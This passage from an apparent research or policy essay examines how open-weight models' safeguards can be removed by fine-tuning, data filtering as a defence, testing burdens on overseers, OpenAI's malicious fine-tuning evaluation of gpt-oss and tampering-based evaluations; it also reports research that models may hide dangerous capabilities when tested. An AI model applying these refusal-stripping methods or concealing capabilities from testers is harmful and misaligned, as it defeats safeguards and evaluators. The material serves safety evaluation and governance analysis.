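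Casper and colleagues reached a similar view of the whole field in 2026. Researchers often report that their own defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but in tests by others, even the best defences last only several hundred steps. One step can cover dozens of examples, so the two figures are closer than they look. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps cover 9,600. Still, several hundred steps is very little protection against a modifier who can pay for thousands. Defences that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes developers less likely to use them.

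### Filtering the pretraining data

A more promising approach is to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with hazardous biology filtered out.

Pretraining data contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read or even for a large model to check cheaply. The team therefore filtered in two stages:

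1. A program searched each document for terms from a list of words linked to hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data, which was true of about 92% of them.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each one was to contain hazardous material. Documents above a set threshold were left out.

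The second stage keeps harmless texts that happen to use the listed words, such as a news story about a pathogen in lettuce. Filtering this way took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had caught, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining data.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but much worse on tests of hazardous biology. On the harder of the two biology tests, which doesn't show the model the possible answers side by side, they did no better than chance.

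The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents of biology related to biological threats, going through the set twice. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the team's unlearned models withstood. Training on encyclopedia articles, which had defeated circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

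This is the best evidence so far that adding an ability is harder than bringing one out, but it has weaknesses. The team ran the attacks themselves, while the figure of several hundred steps for other defences comes from outside testers, so a fair comparison would need outsiders to attack the filtered models too. O'Brien and colleagues say that stronger attacks would probably recover more. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak in biology. They stopped training it once it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They partly corrected for such shortcuts by dropping items that other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868. But a model this weak in biology is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning a frontier model would need.

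### What it costs to put knowledge back

Each attack used 300 million tokens, which is a lot of text, but took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. It would cost about $134 at the $0.44 per million tokens that Tinker charged in 2026 for a model of similar size. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly manage several thousand.

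They consider the cost of data a stronger barrier. The researchers who made the WMDP tests and the accompanying documents reported spending more than $200,000 on them, about 1,500 times what the training would cost. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good dataset for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. A dataset of truly dangerous instructions could be even harder to make, because few people have the expertise.

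That estimate could be too high or too low. Nobody has measured how the effort put into such a dataset affects how much a model learns from it, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether getting data is a meaningful obstacle. Someone who wants help with only one step of a procedure doesn't need text as broad as the documents in this experiment, and may need far less of it. If one group publishes its modified model, others can use it without making a dataset of their own.

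This gives little protection when data is plentiful, as it is for image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Where filtering does not help

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning certain information, but the model can still use that information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with the help of another model. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Someone could therefore give the model the right papers, or connect it to a search engine to find them.

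How much this matters depends on what the person could have done without the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little if the user could have found the information with a search engine. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding and using specialist information, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would be less useful than an unfiltered one, but more useful than a search engine alone. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly on large models.

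Circuit breaking partly addresses this weakness. A model with both defences mostly failed to answer the biology questions even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

The team also tried to teach the filtered models false biology. They had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and added the results to the training data. This failed and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely resembled biology helped them guess the right answers.

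Filtering pretraining data works for removing dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't seem to stop fine-tuning from making a model willing to behave harmfully. Other researchers have filtered out toxic and harmful text, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the resulting models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect the difference arises because technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove them. A model doesn't need any particular fact to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

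Results are mixed even for technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data has worked for broad fields but not for some niche scientific topics, and that when OpenAI tried it on its open models, the company's own tests found it ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how, so it is hard to tell whether filtering itself failed or only the version they tried. Larger models also learn more from each example, so a filter may have to catch a greater share of the hazardous text. A filter that misses one document in a hundred might be good enough for a model with 7 billion weights but not for one with a trillion.

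People can also get around these defences without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that research on tamper resistance has focused too much on harmful training. People who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or its internal signals while it runs, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning. Merging, compressing or deleting selected weights can also weaken safeguards, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers haven't yet tested tamper-resistant methods against these changes alongside deliberate attacks.

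A developer can filter most texts on dangerous pathogens out of the training data and still have a useful general model. But cyberattack and defence draw on the same knowledge, so Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Training data is also easier to make for hacking than for biology, so filtering may be least practical for the dangerous capability that would be easiest to restore through fine-tuning.

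## The argument that cheap fine-tuning weakens oversight, premise by premise

Weak safeguards are one problem for overseers. In 2023 Chan and colleagues described another, which is the sheer number of models. If enough people can make capable models, the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities may fall behind. The argument has four steps:

1. As fine-tuning gets cheaper and easier to share, more people make models that someone ought to test for dangerous capabilities.
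2. Good tests are expensive, and even the best ones miss things.
3. Nobody can reliably make modifiers pay for the tests, because modifiers are scattered and some are anonymous.
4. Testers therefore examine a smaller share of the models that need it.

The argument does not depend on model builders meaning harm. Chan and colleagues expected people to build capable models for legitimate reasons, such as adapting one to their own needs or giving one away. Harm could come later if someone else misuses the model or if it behaves in ways its maker never intended.

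The same paper contains a separate argument about misuse, which does depend on malicious people. In its example, small groups already want to carry out chemical attacks. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change what they hope to gain, but it lowers the cost of an attack, so more of them should find one worthwhile. Someone who doubts that a model would help such groups much can reject this argument and still accept the one about oversight.

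The paper's argument about oversight rests only on people sharing costs by pooling computers and merging models. But cheap training services also increase the number of people who modify models, so the argument would hold even without pooling or merging.

The argument also assumes, though the four steps don't state it, that testing capacity grows more slowly than the number of models. Chan and colleagues considered a dedicated testing organisation and thought it might struggle to keep up, depending on how capable a model has to be, or how much computing must have gone into it, before it needs a test.

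### How many derivatives need a test

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026), but testers have far less work than that number suggests. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a substantial share of the models on public sites are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of fairly few original releases. A compressed copy can do roughly what the original can, or slightly less. Training a small model to write product descriptions doesn't make it more useful to someone building a bomb.

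Even the alarming derivatives often need no capability test of their own. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face carries thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models, including hundreds made from OpenAI's open models. A capability test of the original model covers these versions too, if the testers got past its refusals. But developers seldom report such tests. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's, whose developer had reported testing it under adversarial fine-tuning before release.

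Few people can fine-tune the largest models, which further limits the number of worrying derivatives. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers according to their means.

| Actor | What they have | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Existing software and published tricks for getting past refusals | Run models that others have made |
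| Skilled developers | A single server and public fine-tuning tools | Train a LoRA correction or edit the weights |
| Professional teams | Enough engineers for large projects | Fine-tune all the weights and build agents around the model |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | Most of what the original developer could do |

The tiers should be considered together, because ordinary users can run whatever a professional team publishes. The developer of an open-weight model can't give only some tiers access. Because fine-tuning a very large model is difficult, fewer people can make a dangerous version, but this difficulty doesn't limit how many can use it once someone publishes it.

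This answers the objection that the largest models are safe because they are hard to fine-tune. If only a few teams can produce the most dangerous derivatives, there may be only a few such models to test thoroughly, and the difficulty becomes finding them among two million others.

For less demanding modifications, the number of people matters more. Chan and colleagues noted that OpenAI had about 375 employees in 2023 and Anthropic about 160. Companies of that size could pursue only a handful of projects at once, however cheap each became, while the people outside them could together try far more. AI companies have grown since then, but people outside them still greatly outnumber their employees.

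### What automated tests can settle

The obvious reply to the claim that testing is expensive is to automate the tests. Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), compares the three main ways of testing for dangerous capabilities. Automated tests give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. In human uplift trials, researchers give one group access to a model and a similar group only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do.

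Automated tests are by far the cheapest. Zhang describes one with 322 questions about practical virology, written by virologists with doctorates, and another with more than 2,400 questions on skills such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens per answer, running both tests on one model would cost about $40 at the $15 per million tokens Moonshot charges for output from its largest model. Testing 4,000 models would cost about $160,000. The real figure would be higher, because nobody hosts most derivatives and the tester would have to load each one, but a government institute could afford it.

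A model that gets basic virology wrong when performing as well as it can is unlikely to guide anyone through an experiment. A good score is harder to interpret, because fixed questions don't reproduce the back-and-forth between a model and a person who needs help with a laboratory problem. A trial with human participants can measure that better. Zhang cites one from March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, in which novices answered questions relevant to biosecurity. Those who could use several leading models were about four times as accurate as those who had only internet search. But that trial tested knowledge, not laboratory work. The results of such trials also depend heavily on who takes part and how long they get, and nobody could run one for every derivative model.

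Thorough automated testing is also harder than sending a model questions, because the tester has to fine-tune each derivative to find out how dangerous it could become. Casper and colleagues identify the computing power this takes as a particular obstacle to testing thousands of models. Models also differ in design, and new ones appear all the time. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to find models that break the sites' rules.

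More money would not make the tests conclusive. Zhang quotes David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2023 paper and told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic said that, after extensive testing of its own model Claude Opus 4.6, it could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

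Automation therefore makes it much cheaper to rule out models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. Testing the more capable models is still slow, expensive and uncertain.

### Who pays, and which models people download

A company that releases a large model can pay experts to test it, but a student who fine-tunes that model can't. If the student publishes the result under a pseudonym, a regulator would also have trouble identifying them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring modifiers to test their models, but warns that this would bring a larger and more varied group of people under regulation. Toh and Jain write that no mechanism currently ensures that derivatives are evaluated before people use them, and that the gap between the model that was tested and the models in use widens with each generation of derivatives.

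But testers can download and examine a public model without money or permission from whoever modified it. They also don't need to examine every model if most people use the same few, and downloads are heavily concentrated.

Suppose testers can do 50 thorough evaluations a year, and 40 models are capable enough to need one in the first year. Some years later, 4,000 models are, but 50 of them account for 80% of all downloads.

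| Situation | Models that need a test | Models tested | Share of models tested | Share of downloads covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Later, testers pick at random | 4,000 | 50 | 1.25% | About 1.25% on average |
| Later, testers pick the most downloaded | 4,000 | 50 | 1.25% | 80% |

Oversight has almost collapsed when measured by the number of models covered, but has lost a fifth of its coverage when measured by downloads. Testers do examine a smaller share of models in both of the later cases, as the argument concludes, but that share is a poor measure of how well the public is protected.

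Which count matters depends on the harm. If a derivative sometimes gives dangerous medical advice by accident, the damage grows with the number of people who use it, so testing the models that account for 80% of downloads prevents most of it. But someone planning deliberate mass harm needs only one model, and could choose an untested one from the remaining 20%. An attacker who wanted to avoid attention might even prefer a model that nobody had examined.

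Popularity is also a poor guide to ability. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* tested more than 2,000 models, comparing each fine-tuned version only with others descended from the same original. Every family it examined contained little-used models that performed better overall than the popular base versions. The study measured performance, not danger, so it doesn't show that the most dangerous derivatives are obscure. But testers who examine only the 50 most downloaded models could easily miss the most capable one.

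The testers could do better by first running cheap automated tests on every model. In the example, if those tests screened out 95% of the 4,000 models, 200 would be left, still four times as many as the testers can handle. The tests would have to screen out 98.75% to leave 50, and the more models they screen out, the greater the chance that a dangerous one is among them. Derivatives that people keep private would not be among the 4,000.

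### Whether an untested derivative adds any risk

Missing a model matters much less if people could do the same harm without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what closed models and older technology already make possible. They propose a six-step analysis: naming the threat and who poses it, setting out the risk that exists without open models, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence that open models increase the risk, assessing how easily new defences could cope, and stating the remaining uncertainties.

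Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say that the gaps don't make those studies wrong, but that none of the six shows by itself that open models add to the risk. They then worked through two cases.

They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools and had better access to the systems they were protecting, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such images existed before, but open image models can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Most of the added risk comes from these derivatives, because once somebody publishes one, people without any skill can use it on a laptop or phone.

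The judgment on software flaws dates from early 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now looks doubtful, since hackers have used an open-weight model against organisations in 14 countries. On biology, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack, but the novices in the 2026 trial did about four times better with models than without. The earlier result is therefore no longer a reliable guide to how much models help, although the two results measure somewhat different things and neither shows that a novice could make a weapon.

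The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can raise total risk substantially even if each one looks acceptable alone. For example, if 20 releases in a row each raised the existing risk by 5%, total risk would be about 2.7 times its starting level.

OpenAI's tests of its open models show how the baseline for judging a new release moves. Wallace and colleagues compared a version of OpenAI's model that they had fine-tuned to be dangerous with three Chinese open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned this way, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison therefore, if anything, exaggerated how much danger OpenAI's release would add. OpenAI concluded that the release was not substantially more dangerous than what people could already get. Özcan and colleagues call this approach sensible-looking but based on a "moving target". Once OpenAI had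 published its models, the next developer could include them in the baseline.

The objection has a deeper problem, because someone has to test a derivative to find out whether its marginal risk is low. Marginal risk is still useful for deciding how to allocate limited testing capacity. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and light checks for those well below. A derivative of a weak model would get low priority unless there were some sign that its maker had added a dangerous skill. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of, and that it can't settle whether to release a model because it doesn't weigh the benefits.

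### Whether pretraining will become cheap anyway

Suppose that researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Eventually anyone could pretrain a dangerous model from scratch, and it would hardly matter whether fine-tuning was cheap. Chan and colleagues raised this objection themselves and answered it with a calculation. They took a reported cost of $100 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and assumed that the cost of matching it would halve every nine months. The cost would fall to $1,000 after t months, where

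100,000,000 × 0.5^(t/9) = 1,000

This gives t ≈ 150 months, or about 12 years. They thought societies could use that time to develop broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, for example, or to strengthen liability law.

The nine-month figure comes from a study of computer vision, so it is only a rough guide to language models. OpenAI's larger open model, released in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, allows a rough check. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours, or $4.2 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. It is very likely better than GPT-4 for the purposes that matter here, because Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model of the time on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had halved every nine months, it would still have been about $11 million by then.

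A fall from $100 million to $4.2 million in 29 months means the cost halved about every six months. At that rate it would reach $1,000 after nearly nine years, around the end of 2031, instead of after 12. This estimate uses only two models and leaves out staff, data and failed runs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the $100 million covered.

The choice of $1,000 as the end point matters at least as much, because that is a hobbyist's budget. A criminal organisation or a small company might have $1 million. The cost would fall to that level in five years at the original rate, or in about three and a half at the faster one, which is roughly now. For these groups, the wait in the 2023 calculation may be almost over for a model of GPT-4's level. For more capable models, the wait starts later and from a higher price.

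None of this makes oversight easier. If thousands of groups could pretrain capable models, there would be even more models to test, and no original developer to test them before release. Falling pretraining costs are a reason to expect restrictions on releasing weights to work only for a limited time. For now, fine-tuning is still a much cheaper way to get a capable model, at a few dollars a run compared with a million or more for pretraining.

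### What defenders and outside researchers gain

Cheap fine-tuning helps testers as well as modifiers, since it lowers the cost of testers' experiments. Chan and colleagues list research among the main benefits of accessible fine-tuning and give the example of the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns from its training that A is B often fails to work out that B is A. Researchers found it by fine-tuning models on invented facts, an experiment that academics without large budgets can now easily afford.

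Open weights also make other kinds of scrutiny possible. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model let independent researchers do safety research on a system close to the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. They also note that the safety filters on closed models can block legitimate work. For instance, researchers who wanted to simulate how people behave online needed a model that would produce toxic comments.

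This is the best reason to doubt that testing capacity will stay fixed while the number of models grows. In the invented example, the later years might bring 500 evaluations instead of 50. But cheaper fine-tuning doesn't reduce the cost of hiring virologists or running trials with human volunteers, which make up much of the cost of a thorough evaluation. Outside researchers also choose what they study, and if a hundred teams all choose the same famous model, they will learn a lot about it but nothing about its derivatives. Tse and colleagues, who broadly favour openness, say that its safety benefits depend on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

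Defenders against cyberattack gain the most. A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines to look for flaws in its software or investigate a break-in, without sending confidential data to a provider. Kapoor and colleagues cite work in which language models extended the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a tool that feeds programs unexpected input to make them fail. But Zhang points out that a defender has to guard against every flaw, while an attacker needs to find only one. Defenders of the most sensitive systems are also reluctant to rely on AI tools that still make mistakes. An early poll of experts suggested that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Chan and colleagues left open which side would benefit more, and accepted that better automated defence could reduce the total damage even if attacks became more frequent.

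Chan and colleagues were more pessimistic about chemical and biological attacks. The main defenders there are states, which have to identify and then punish the attackers. States can already afford whatever models they want, but Chan and colleagues think states mostly lack sensors in the right places and legal authority across borders, and cheaper fine-tuning provides neither.

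## Testing a model that others can retrain

Toh and Jain conclude that an evaluation of a released model doesn't transfer to its derivatives, because an audit covers only the weights that the testers had. This is true of tests of the model as released. But testers can also fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as they can make it and measure the result, which tells them something about derivatives nobody has made yet.

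### The highest capability within reach

The testers need to know the highest capability that anyone could get out of the released weights by fine-tuning them within a given budget. This is the model's reachable capability:

R(W, B) = the highest C(f(W)) over every modification f that costs at most B

W stands for the released weights, f is one way of modifying them, and C(f(W)) is the modified model's score on a test of dangerous capability. The budget B has to include data and expert time as well as computing.

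Nobody can try every possible modification. A tester who tries some of them learns only that the reachable capability is at least as high as the best result:

score as released ≤ the tester's best score ≤ reachable capability

Suppose a model correctly answers 30% of the questions on a virology test before fine-tuning, and 55% after the tester's most successful fine-tuning run. The capability that others could reach by fine-tuning it is then at least 55%, but it could be 56% or 90%. Even this minimum assumes that the scores reflect the model's capability, and they will be too high if the model saw the answers during training.

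The definition also shows when a test of the original model covers its derivatives. Suppose somebody spends b on fine-tuning W and publishes the result, W′. Anything that a second modifier can reach from W′ with the remaining B − b was already reachable from W with the whole budget:

R(W′, B − b) ≤ R(W, B)

A thorough test with a budget of $1 million would therefore cover a long chain of derivatives, as long as the people who made them spent less than $1 million in total. It wouldn't cover a derivative that a company had spent $5 million teaching molecular biology. If the company published that derivative, someone with $10,000 could build on far more training than the testers' budget could have paid for.

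Most derivatives are far below such a limit. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open models, it assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. At Tinker's July 2026 price of $7.40 for a run of 10 million tokens on that model, $1 million would pay for about 135,000 runs. A derivative is more likely to go beyond what the developer tested because of unusual data than because of extra computing. A small run on a laboratory's unpublished notes would cost very little, but it would use material that the testers didn't have.

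### Why reachable capability can rise after release

A released model's weights don't change, but each year modifiers can do more with them for the same money. A new training method may bring out more of what the model learned. Someone may publish a dataset that used to cost $200,000 to make, and other modifiers can then use it for free. Prices sometimes rise, as Tinker's did, but published methods and datasets stay available.

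People can also get more from a model by giving it better tools, without changing its weights. OpenAI had already shown that a web browser substantially improved its models' scores on biology tests. To find out what browsing would add to another company's open-weight model, Wallace and colleagues tested Deep Research, a product from the search company Perplexity that appears to run on DeepSeek R1. Perplexity built it after DeepSeek published the weights, so DeepSeek couldn't have tested it before release.

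Even if an audit from last year accurately recorded what the testers achieved, it can be a poor guide to what people who retrain the model can achieve now.

### How OpenAI tried to make its model dangerous in biology

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning systems and the ability to collect specialist data, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's staff and its most effective training methods.

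OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. It stopped refusing almost entirely, and did as well as before on a test of general scientific knowledge. They then trained it on biology, using public datasets, OpenAI's internal data and web-search exercises. In early experiments the model had been furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

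The main baseline was o3 because OpenAI had already judged it to be below its "High" level for biology, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The version of o3 tested did not refuse requests. The table gives results on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
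|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory protocol | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on making a biological threat | 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Work out why an experiment failed, using unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better |

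An ordinary test of a released model can reveal little about what the model could do after fine-tuning. On the written-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline. Some of the improvement across the four tests came from removing refusals and some from greater ability. But the fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training designed for that purpose.

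SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

### Why training on hacking added so little

For cyberattacks, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. They gave it hacking tools and a browser but blocked websites that published the solutions. For the final test, they held back the professional-level challenges and five simulated computer networks that an attacker had to work through step by step.

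The training hardly helped. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On the simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it got hints.

One reason is that the released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and found something useful with it only 4% of the time. Most failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, and a few hundred hacking exercises did not correct these faults.

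Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several next steps, but nothing added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on his own machine could make that many attempts, but on a live system so many failures would probably expose him.

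These results are good evidence about gpt-oss but much weaker evidence about later models. If weak general skills as an agent were the obstacle, an open-weight model with better general skills could be far more dangerous when used by the same attacker with the same 264 exercises.

### What the test contributed to the release

OpenAI presented these results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, which concluded that the fine-tuned model hadn't reached the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. They also say that the paper isn't the final judgement on risk, which depends on threats and available safeguards as well as test scores.

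OpenAI also had outsiders check its method before the release. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an early draft and a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine. For example, METR had asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI responded with the dataset of protocols with errors. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

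METR's main remaining concern was what score would count as High. When it asked, OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. OpenAI later told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it didn't disclose them. The threshold matters because the comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was below High. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using for it. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in written protocols, so a large part of the case for release depended on that one test.

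METR also points out that OpenAI's exercise left out the case where an attacker builds on someone else's retraining. A biology start-up might retrain the model on a large scale for its own purposes and then publish the weights, as with the $5 million derivative in the example above. Nobody involved would need to mean any harm until the last step.

Even with these gaps, OpenAI did more than most developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, don't account for the risks specific to open weights, and it proposes four approaches that would. Developers had used all four for only one of the 37 families, and had used none for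 most of them.

### Tampering as a way of testing

Fine-tuning can also reveal weaknesses that don't depend on a model's weights being open. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked models protected by unlearning or safety training, both with prompts designed to get past the protection and by tampering with the models' weights or internal signals. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompts they had kept out of the comparison.

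They also found that a model's resistance to all these attacks depends on only a few underlying factors. A tester can therefore get some idea of whether a new prompt would work before anyone has invented it. This also helps with hosted models, whose customers can send prompts but can't reach the weights.

Tse and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that ordinary tests show only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, while tampering gives a tighter upper bound. Someone who can change the weights can generally get at least as much out of a model as someone who can only write prompts, so a strong tampering attack can give a cautious estimate of what prompts will achieve. This is not a guaranteed upper bound, because the evidence is a correlation. For people who can change the weights, a tampering test still gives only a lower bound, although usually a much higher one than a test of the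 released model gives.

Low prices help the testers here. Suppose that each fine-tuning run, with its own random order of examples, has a 5% chance of breaking a safeguard. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs n runs, where

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

This gives n = 59. At $7.40 a run, the training would cost about $440. A university group could easily afford that and could repeat the training with several methods.

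Results are only comparable if different groups run the attacks in the same way, and small changes in software or in the wording of questions have already undermined published claims about safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared toolkit. It includes harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning that may accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and attacks in several languages, along with standard tests of what the model will do afterwards. It also measures general ability, so a tester can tell a dangerous derivative from one that has stopped refusing but also become useless.

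Cheap fine-tuning runs can show that a safeguard is weak, but even 59 of them can't show that a capability is out of reach. Supervised fine-tuning, the kind $7.40 buys, barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. In biology, OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning, which costs more and takes more skill.

### How hard the testers try

A tester has only weeks to try what modifiers can keep trying for as long as people use the model. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they might have fallen short. Their datasets were small and left out whole areas, with many exercises on breaking codes but none on real software flaws that nobody had yet reported. The software they built around the model was simple, and other researchers had done better by having one copy of a model assign tasks to other copies.

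They also didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They had some reason to think it would add little. Although OpenAI had roughly halved several of its biology datasets, the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability trained without those cuts. But this evidence is indirect, and they name further pretraining as one way to make the model more capable.

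In other respects, OpenAI probably had more resources and expertise than most attackers would. Few people outside the large AI companies have comparable training systems, and a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of its datasets. So the test may have overstated what a small group could do in August 2025, though a well-funded group in 2027 may still be able to do more than the test showed. Other developers' tests may be weaker, because a company that hopes to publish a model has little incentive to keep looking for risks that would stop it from doing so.

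A score that stops rising as testers put in more effort suggests that they have drawn out most of the model's capability. OpenAI had many copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, and scores stayed flat beyond a certain number of copies. METR had recommended that OpenAI provide graphs of score against effort for both biology and cyberattack. A flat line shows only that more of the same effort won't help, and a new method could still raise the score.

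A model might also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Earlier work had found that a single model with 70 billion weights distinguished internally between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight models of different sizes and found that this effect scales predictably with size. The researchers warn that models may conceal dangerous capabilities during testing. A tester who sees a low score can't easily rule this out, although a model can recognize a test without hiding anything.

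Fine-tuning should reduce this problem, because reinforcement learning rewards right answers and so discourages the model from holding back. But it can't reward an answer the model never gives. If a model always held back, the tester would have to train it on correct answers, and might then struggle to tell whether the training had revealed the ability or taught it. The difference matters less for an open-weight model, because someone who modified the model using the same examples would get the same ability either way.

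### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Governments can learn roughly what an open-weight model will be able to do before it appears, because the best closed models usually develop the same abilities first. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind, and *TamperBench* puts the gap at several months. If a closed model became able to help novices with a biological weapon in January, defenders could expect an open model with the same ability between July and the following January.

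That lag is useful for planning, but it's an average over general tests, and models don't improve equally at everything. The UK AI Security Institute studies the lag in cyberattack capability separately. The usual figures also compare models as their developers released them. Someone who fine-tunes an open model for one dangerous task may close part of the gap on that task, so the lag in what open models can do after fine-tuning could be shorter than the lag in published scores.

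Assessments of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks can quickly go out of date. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below the High level for cyberattack. *Open-weight models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, lists an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The model turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into attacks that worked after a single click. It did this for six releases of the browser, at a cost Epoch AI puts at roughly $1,000. An attacker can see from a published fix where the flaw is, so this is easier than finding a new one. But users are still exposed during the days or weeks before the fix reaches them.

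### The American proposal to watch and then act

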